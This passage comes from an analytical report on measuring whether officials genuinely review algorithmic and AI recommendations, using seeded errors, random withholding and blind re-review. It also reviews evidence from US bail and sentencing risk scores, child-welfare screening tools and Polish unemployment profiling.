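The most direct method is to have officials record a judgment before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design. An office could use it on a random sample of cases to limit the extra work. But officials may defend an answer more firmly once they have written it down, so the results may make review look stronger than it is in an office where they normally see the draft first. The published studies are also a limited guide to public offices because 20 of the 22 used lay participants.

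Random withholding measures the influence of advice without asking officials for a first answer. The tool runs on every case, but the system hides its recommendation in, say, a tenth of them, chosen at random. Suppose officials' decisions match the recommendation in 96% of the cases where they see it and 88% of those where they don't. The eight-point difference is the average effect of showing the recommendation, and the other 88 points are agreement that would have occurred anyway. A trial in Wisconsin randomized whether judges saw a pretrial risk score. Random withholding can't identify the particular cases in which someone deferred. Officials may also apply habits learned from the tool when they work without it, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

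In blind re-review, a second official decides the same file without seeing the tool's output or the first decision, which provides an estimate of the right answer. The sample must include accepted recommendations, since they contain the missed errors, and it must be large because those errors are rare. Offices A and B each accepted 960 recommendations, of which 40 were wrong in Office A and 14 in Office B. Re-reviewing 100 accepted cases from each would turn up about four errors in Office A and one or two in Office B, too few to tell a failing office from a good one.

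Careful officials also disagree with each other, so the agency needs to send some files to two blind re-reviewers to find out how much disagreement to expect. If the two reach different results on 10% of files, an original reviewer who differs from one of them at the same rate is not unusual.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect and the easiest to misuse. A very short time can show that review did not happen, since nobody reads a 90-page referral in three minutes, but a long one may only mean that the official was interrupted. Speed also doesn't show how good a review was. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Logs of which source documents the official opened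 are a little more useful, because a reviewer who never opened the hearing record can't have checked the summary against it.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at escalations and near-miss reports alongside the quality of overrides. These are worth collecting, but staff can only report errors that someone noticed.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that an evaluator places in the workflow to test whether reviewers notice it. Seeded errors let evaluators test reviewers even when real errors are rare, because the evaluator decides how many to plant and knows the right answer to each.

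*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing how well AI systems judge scientific work, and much of it could be used to test human reviewers. The evaluator first establishes the right answer to a case independently and keeps a verified copy. She then changes one thing in the draft, for example by removing a document from the summary or substituting the wrong statute. Because she changes only one thing, she knows exactly what a reviewer missed. She puts the altered draft into the ordinary queue with unaltered drafts for other test cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

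No seeded error should reach a claimant. The safest test uses a closed case with the identifying details changed, and the system withdraws it as soon as the reviewer signs. If an agency uses a live case, another official should already have decided it properly, and the software has to block the test version from being sent.

The protocol also compares a neutral condition with one that asks for an audit. For reviewers, this would mean giving some the drafts as usual and telling others to look for mistakes. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors when told to look and 30% in ordinary work, they know enough to find most errors but usually aren't looking for them or don't have time to.

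Results depend heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. A misspelt name is much easier to catch than a missing page, so the mix should match the tool's actual mistakes, including omissions. Frequency also matters, because reviewers may become unusually wary if one test draft in four is wrong when the normal figure is one in 20.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has decades of experience with a similar method. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how federal auditors began testing the IRS telephone helpline in 1978 with questions whose answers they knew. In the first, small audit, about 87% of the responses were correct. The IRS disputed the auditors' methods over the following decade and in 1988 set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors found reliable a year later. An agency that plants errors should expect the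 same argument about whether its tests are representative, and would do well to agree the mix of errors with its reviewers' managers beforehand.

An IRS pilot also shows the risk of testing a tool and its users together. In 1989 the IRS tried out software that guided helpline staff through the questions to ask, and early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The auditors then pointed out that the IRS had not considered whether staff were using the software properly or using it at all.

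Seeding takes staff time and some knowledge of experiments. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such testing with checklists, which might ask whether someone has told reviewers that they tend to overtrust AI. They suggest that an agency could start with the checklist and test only if the results are unclear. That seems to rely too much on the checklist, since Office A could pass every item.

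### How many seeded errors are enough

A useful test can be fairly small. If reviewers missed 5% of errors, the chance that they would catch all of 60 seeded ones is 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. So if they miss none of the 60, the agency can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. When reviewers miss none, dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate. That limit is roughly 15% with 20 seeded errors and 1% with about 300. A single miss among 60 raises the limit from about 5% to just under 8%.

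Sixty would also easily be enough to tell the two offices apart. Office A would catch about 12, which is consistent with a true catch rate of roughly 12% to 32%. Office B would catch about 43, which is consistent with a rate of roughly 59% to 82%.

These limits apply only to the mix of errors and reviewers in the test. If 12 reviewers see five seeded errors each, the agency learns about the office as a whole but very little about any one reviewer, because someone who misses 30% of errors still has a 17% chance of catching all five.

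### A test with benefits caseworkers

For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from California nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the state's rules. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work unaided and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The suggestions came from real LLMs, but experts had checked them in advance, so the researchers knew which were wrong and could set each simulated chatbot's accuracy at one of ten levels from 53% to 100%.

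Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without a chatbot. The questions were meant to be hard, since they reflected mistakes that food-stamp agencies commonly make. Caseworkers' accuracy rose to 57% with chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate, to 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and to 76% with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate.

Even poor chatbots therefore helped on average, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show, unaided caseworkers got 38% right, while those who saw the wrong suggestion got about 20%, roughly half as many. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but ignorance of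 the rules can't easily explain it.

Caseworkers also often failed to use correct suggestions. Their accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers without suggestions scored 22%, and those whose suggestions were all correct scored 65%. Copying the suggestions would have scored 100%. In the group with the best chatbots, at most 4% of suggestions were wrong, yet caseworkers got 24% of the questions wrong, so most of their mistakes must have been introduced errors.

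Caseworkers in the study by Gosciak and colleagues seem to have been unable to tell good chatbot advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. This seems a more basic problem than good advice going unused, which the researchers expect to be the larger problem as chatbots improve. Urging caseworkers to trust the tool more would have recovered some right answers and lost others. Time logs would not have revealed any of this, because the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

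The study had only five to eight participants at each accuracy level below 96%, so the point where the plateau begins is a rough estimate. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them gave similar results. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions and showed no policy citations that a sceptical caseworker could check. They also did not record participants' first answers, so nobody can calculate a switch fraction from the data.

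Each caseworker took a single assessment, so the experiment can't show what months of use would do. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a companion 14-week field pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, and usage declined over time. That counts against growing dependence in the group as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the people who kept using the chatbot checked its answers less.

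### Detecting drift

Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time and rarely track how it changes. Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often an agency should repeat its tests. Ho and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, which is probably the only approach that would work for gradual erosion of review.

After the baseline at launch, the agency would need a steady supply of comparable tests. It could prepare a large bank of seeded errors at the start and assign them to months at random, so that later tests are no harder than earlier ones. No reviewer should see the same case twice. The agency should track the same reviewers over time as well as the office average, because turnover can lower the average even if nobody's review has weakened.

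Override rates can't show whether human review is real, because they change with the tool's accuracy, which can shift quickly. Ho and colleagues describe a tool that Wisconsin used for six months to clear holds on unemployment claims. Its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%.

Suppose an office catches 80% of seeded errors at launch and then plants 20 a month. It should catch about 16. Even if the quality of review stays the same, the office will catch 12 or fewer in about 3% of months, so it has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one such month in a year. It is therefore sensible to run another batch after a bad month before blaming anyone.

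A slow decline is much harder to confirm than a collapse. By the usual statistical standards, an office needs about 40 seeded errors before and 40 after to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share that reviewers catch. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs nearly 300 in each period, which takes more than a year per period at 20 a month. Small offices could pool their results and periodically repeat the explicit audit. If reviewers still find as many errors when told to look, but fewer in ordinary work, they still have the skill but have lost either the attention or the time.

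### When outcomes cannot settle who was right

Case outcomes are only a partial check on human review, because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant and jails him, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date. Scoring a judge's overrides by their outcomes would therefore test only her decisions to release. Appeals have a similar gap, since they reveal errors only in the cases of people who appeal.

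A single known outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was right. If a defendant has a 10% chance of missing court, releasing him may be the right decision, even though one in ten such defendants will miss it. Averages over many similar cases can show whether an official judges risk well.

Some questions have no agreed answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. In these cases, an agency can still test narrow points that do have an answer, such as whether the draft left out a document or cited a repealed rule.

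An evaluator can also measure the draft's influence without deciding which outcome is right. She would take closed cases on which experienced officials, working unaided, split evenly between two lawful outcomes. For each case, she would prepare two equally sound drafts that reach opposite results and give each official one of them at random. If 80% of officials adopt the outcome in the draft they receive, claimants will succeed 80% of the time when the draft recommends granting the claim and 20% of the time when it recommends refusal. That 60-point difference would be due entirely to the draft, even though no official had made an error.

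## How judges have responded to risk scores

The longest record of how officials respond to software's advice comes from American criminal courts, some of which have used risk scores for decades. Most of these scores are points checklists like the one described earlier, and the judge can reject the recommendation that comes with the total. Before trial, the recommendation may be to release the defendant or to require money bail, a sum he must pay to leave jail. At sentencing, it may be to replace jail with probation.

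These tools predict only moderately well. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. If one defendant went on to miss court or be rearrested and another did not, a tool in that range would give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

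### Virginia's sentencing score

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. The legislature wanted to free up prison space by diverting the lowest-risk quarter of them. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet of the judge's paperwork recommended an alternative punishment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways, and that the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

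An earlier, longer version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), compares defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were very similar, but only those below the cutoff got the recommendation. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert defendants. Even that figure overstates their deference, because many of the defendants they diverted would probably have received a lenient sentence anyway. Near the cutoff, the recommendation kept only about six in a hundred defendants out of jail or prison.

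The number of people incarcerated did not fall. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning, so harsher sentences for high scorers cancelled out leniency for low scorers. If the score had helped judges pick out the most dangerous offenders, reoffending should still have dropped, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a drop.

Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous terms of incarceration added 9. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same guideline sentence. The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 percentage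 points.

Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert a Black defendant than a white one with the same score and guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial gaps in sentencing widened statewide, but the gaps did widen in the courts that responded most to the score.

Judges also used the score less over time. The jump in sentence length at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, shrank the year after, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The novelty and the effect of the initial training may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the score didn't help them. In a statewide survey, only half said they always or almost always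 considered it, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found judges quite divided in their attitudes to these tools.

Most felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors, who could see the score while they negotiated, shaped many of those sentences. The figures therefore reflect how prosecutors and judges together responded to the scores, and they can't isolate the judges' response.

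### Kentucky's default and the fear of blame

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson first studied the reform, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) summarise the results. The release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its starting level within a couple of years. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges almost never released anyone without money bail, while others did so for more than 70% of these defendants.

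*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows that Kentucky's judges did respond to the advice, at least at first. Judges could already see a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and the state kept calculating it the same way, but low and moderate levels now came with a recommendation. Albright compared those cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation, and found that decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50%. Part of that rise came from judges who had previously paid no attention to the risk level. After allowing for them, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

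The two findings are compatible. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 24 lenient decisions in a hundred to 36, and judges would still be overruling the default most of the time. The studies also measure different outcomes, since a defendant who pays his bail is released even though the judge's decision was not lenient. Albright's data end in 2013, so they offer little evidence on whether the effect lasted.

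The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, whoever wrote the recommendation takes part of the blame. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognised as low risk.

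A second Virginia score, for sex offenders, provides similar evidence. The guidelines used it only to permit longer sentences, yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency they had previously considered too risky, and several judges told them so.

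The same motive can make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. A score can also expose a judge to criticism. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

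This kind of deference differs from automation bias. A judge who follows a recommendation because it protects her may have read the file closely and disagreed with the tool. Better training in spotting the tool's errors wouldn't change her decision.

### Wisconsin's field trial

Virginia and Kentucky introduced their scores for everyone at once, so researchers had to infer the effects from score cutoffs and the dates the scores took effect. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized field trial of risk scores in court. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners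 saw the assessment in half of the hearings they ran and did not have to follow it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The tool produced a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision matched it when hidden | Judge's decision matched it when shown |
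|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

Showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the trial followed the advice 70% of the time, but judges agreed with it almost exactly as often without seeing it. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation and may have carried habits over.

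Judges who saw the advice rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of those for a signature bond. They overrode the tool mainly to be more lenient. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but with hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

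Judges who saw the advice did not make significantly fewer mistakes. Randomization let the researchers measure this without knowing what any particular defendant given cash bail would have done if released on a signature. Since chance decided which hearings included a score, both groups should contain the same share of people who would miss court if released that way. Suppose that when judges saw the score, the share of defendants given cash bail rose by five percentage points, and the share who got a signature bond and then missed court fell by two. Two of the five extra points must then have been people who would have missed court, and the other three people who would have turned up.

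With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake. They also estimated that the tool deciding alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly the better choice for anyone who considers one needless cash bail at least 1.6 times as bad as one missed appearance. For violent crime, the judge was better even if a needless cash bail was only about a third as bad as a violent offence.

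The analysis used interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would print the scores for every eligible defendant in custody. The county's justice council heard the study's results only four years later.

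### Which judges override well

An average effect near zero can hide some judges who improve on the tool and others who do worse than it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) looked for both kinds of judge in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial score. Courts there assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

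A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who miss court dates or are arrested again because she releases fewer people. To avoid rewarding strictness, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 70% of defendants, the study compares her results with those of releasing the 70% who have the lowest risk scores. Any remaining difference in missed court dates and new arrests reflects whom she chose to release.

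On average, overrides raised this misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. By comparison, Office A in the earlier example of two benefits offices did more harm than good with its overrides but still beat chance.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they also treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more evenly than it did. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so override rates would not have identified them. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

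The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they paid more attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, while the less skilled judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The less skilled judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases.

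The study covered only 62 judges, so the skilled group is about six people. That is enough to show that good overrides are possible, but the evidence on what these judges do differently is only suggestive.

### The case for deferring more

If most overrides make matters worse, perhaps judges should follow the algorithm more often. The best-known evidence for this is a simulation published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any rise in crime. It could have done either while also reducing racial disparities.

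Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive similar cases at random. The defendants a lenient judge releases and a strict judge would have jailed show how such people behave when free. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, when they should have started with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious.

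A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, which weakens the case for judicial intuition. The model applies a judge's usual priorities consistently from case to case, so inconsistency seems to cause much of the judges' error.

Stevenson and Doleac reply that such simulations probably overestimate judges' mistakes because they count every departure from predicted risk as an error. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may know that he is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves another chance. This objection is strong at sentencing, where the law lets judges consider culpability as well as risk. Sparing the young is therefore a lawful use of discretion, which more deference to the scores would have taken away.

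The objection is weaker for bail, where the law in both Kleinberg's and Angelova's settings allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to influence bail decisions too. It may well do so, but a judge who acts on it is pursuing an aim the law doesn't give her. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the inaccurate judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness, and found that they did worse on both.

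Even for bail, the case for deference depends on the tool. The model in Kleinberg's simulation was purpose-built and far more complex than Wisconsin's nine-factor assessment. The Wisconsin assessment did worse than the judges it advised, but it may still rank defendants reasonably well. Its main fault was recommending cash bail too often, and Angelova's comparison removes this kind of fault by holding the release rate fixed. A court could therefore learn from a tool's ranking of defendants and still be right to reject many of its recommendations.

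Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another study of the same bail data, by Ashesh Rambachan, that supports a middle position. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where those mistakes occur clearly improved on judges alone. Letting it decide every case was better or worse depending on how one weighs jailing people against the harm they might do.

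### How far this counts against gradual erosion

Judges in these courts do not appear to have handed their decisions over to the software. In Virginia, the score's influence faded within a few years. Kentucky's release rate rose briefly, then went back down. In the city Angelova studied, judges still often overrode the score after many years of use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects on judges at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

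The Virginia finding is the most persuasive, because the jump at the cutoff measures the recommendation's influence directly and the data cover many years. Kentucky's release rate could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the score. In Wisconsin, the published comparison pools data from the whole trial, so it can't show whether deference grew or shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more studies that follow judges over time.

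The Virginia data also can't distinguish a judge who has stopped looking at the score from one who weighs it every time and usually disagrees, so the score's fading influence doesn't mean that judges are reviewing it carefully.

There are reasons to doubt that judges would treat written AI advice the same way. Risk scores saved them almost no work, since a bail hearing takes minutes with or without one and the judge still has to decide and announce the decision. An AI tool that drafts a ruling can save hours, which gives a busy judge a reason to rely on it even if she doesn't particularly trust it. Risk scores were also easy to ignore. Virginia's guidelines required judges to justify in writing any sentence outside the recommended range, but a judge who disregarded a recommendation to divert and imposed the usual jail term was still within that range.

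Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, where judges are more independent than most officials, though many must face voters or legislators every few years. Agency staff may respond more strongly than judges do. Albright cites a study of US immigration enforcement in which release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software, although the underlying predictions changed at the same time.

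Advice in general can influence judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Prosecutors give their advice in words and with reasons, so it resembles an LLM's output more than a risk score does. Surveys of judges' LLM use have so far recorded what they use the tools for, mainly legal research, but not how much the answers influence them. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested an LLM on the Wisconsin cases and found it less accurate than the judge, but it was deciding alone, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

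The quality of the advice may matter most. Virginia's score explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, so a judge who learned how little it added would have been right to use it less. Experience could have the opposite effect with a tool that is nearly always correct, since each good draft would give an official another reason to check the next one less closely. Judges' declining use of weak scores is good evidence that people don't automatically come to depend on whatever advice they are given, but we can't infer much from it about how they will treat advice that is usually worth following.

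## How caseworkers, police and benefits clerks have responded

In the child welfare offices that researchers have studied most closely, caseworkers mostly kept judging for themselves. In Polish job centres, many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Caseworkers and benefits clerks might be expected to defer more than judges, who have secure positions and a tradition of independence, because they usually have less status and a supervisor can reverse their decisions.

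### Caseworkers who saw the score last

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. In a randomized trial, only some teams could see the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports.

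Each team reviewed the family's history and then the new report, discussed the case, and reached a first view. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on a report, though some took 1 minute and others 40.

Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. The screen that displayed the score also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. The transcripts contain no example of a team using those percentages to decide how much risk justified an investigation.

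Very high and very low scores got more attention. If the score matched the team's view, someone remarked that it sounded about right and the team moved on. If it didn't, they usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where a score changed the decision. In both, the team had intended to close the report but decided to act after seeing a high score, a 16 in one case and a 20 in the other. Across the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly associated.

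Caseworkers had some good reasons for rejecting scores. The tool used 460 pieces of historical data but nothing from the new report, so the score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a divorce had set off a parent's drinking. Other reasons were guesswork. Some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

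The transcripts are good evidence that these teams reached their own decisions, but they don't show that the decisions were right. The caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with them, and they explained away most of those that didn't. This protects a team well against the tool's errors, but the team will also miss much of the tool's good advice. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them. The recordings began soon after the tool arrived and don't show what happened later.

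*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, where teams had at most about 15 minutes for each report. For technical reasons, only the teams that met in the morning could see the score. The tool made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, but the effect was small and faded over time, even though teams seem to have opened the score more often. At most boundaries between risk categories, the change of label had no detectable effect. But investigations increased where the display turned from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), which fits the Colorado finding that people notice extremes.

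This evidence is fairly weak. For the period before the tool arrived, the county's records did not reliably show which sessions met in the morning, so morning teams may always have decided differently from afternoon teams. After launch, morning teams sent 48% of reports for investigation or assessment, compared with 37% in the afternoon, although the average risk score was the same. The score's fading influence could also mean either that staff had learned to disregard it or that they had learned from it and no longer needed it.

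### The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see what staff do when a score is wrong, which neither of these studies shows. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child abuse hotline have used a tool that also gives scores from 1 to 20. They can close a report or recommend an investigation. If the tool scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

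For more than two years, the tool calculated some scores from bad data. Its database queries often wrongly returned zero, for instance when counting past events in a family's history. Many of the errors were small, and most made a family look safer than it was. The county later worked out the correct scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to compare how staff had responded to correct and incorrect scores. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

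Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but the tool clearly influenced which ones they chose. They investigated 71% of the cases that a correctly working tool would have flagged, up from 58%.

Staff were also less likely to follow the scores that were wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases that staff sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

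Staff overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of mistaken ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. This difference is smaller than the one for underestimated risk, and outside the highest scores staff showed little sign of correcting overestimates. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) later reanalysed the data with stronger statistical methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and also found a slight tendency towards automation bias in the flagged cases. The need for approval may have discouraged some overrides. Staff may also have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of investigating a family needlessly.

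The staff didn't know the tool had a fault, but they could correct for it because they had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. Suppose a family had four earlier reports, but the faulty query counted none, so the tool showed a 12 instead of a 17. A hotline worker who opened the family's file, as her job required, would see the four reports and might recommend an investigation because of them, without suspecting that the score was wrong.

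She also had time to do it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that handling a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including gathering the information and writing the report for a supervisor. Many of the staff had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed.

The tool showed staff only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the false zeros if it had also shown the data behind each score. But staff might instead have trusted the display, stopped opening the original records and missed more errors. Nobody tested which would have happened. A written summary of a family's history would carry the same risk that staff stop checking the records.

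Staff caught errors in individual cases, but this did not quickly expose the fault, which lasted until February 2019. The county could have looked for it by checking whether staff kept overriding the score in similar cases. Overrides can correct single decisions, but they help reveal problems with the tool only if someone examines them together.

### Experience and bias in Allegheny

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff hired after the tool arrived would catch its errors as well as those hired before it. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using reports from December 2016 to the end of 2019. They defined senior staff as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Senior staff were far more likely than newer staff to recommend an investigation for similar cases with the same score, and newer staff followed the scores more closely.

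This could mean that newer staff deferred more, that the tool helped them judge risk, or that senior staff had become too ready to investigate. Compensating for the miscalculated scores is a more direct test of whether staff were still thinking for themselves, and the study found no evidence that newer staff were worse at it. The finding still matters for tracking an office over time, because as senior staff retire, the office's decisions will move closer to the tool's scores even if no individual changes how she works.

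The county had hoped the tool would reduce racial bias, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research lab's summary of its own study. The study found instead that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions staff made with it. Fogliato and colleagues also found much smaller disparities in the staff's decisions than the tool would have produced alone, but those disparities were about the same as before the tool was introduced. Staff therefore seem to have prevented the tool from increasing disparities, but it did not make their decisions fairer.

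### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, a clerk entered basic facts such as age and disability, then interviewed the person and recorded the answers. The program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and assigned a profile based on the total. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list, which had 22 options for the question of what mainly kept the person from returning to work.

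About 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. The third was for people the program classed as lacking "employment potential". According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, that profile shut them out of most employment programmes, and they could not appeal.

Officially, the tool was advisory and clerks made the final choice. Niklas reports that in practice many clerks treated its output as the decision. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

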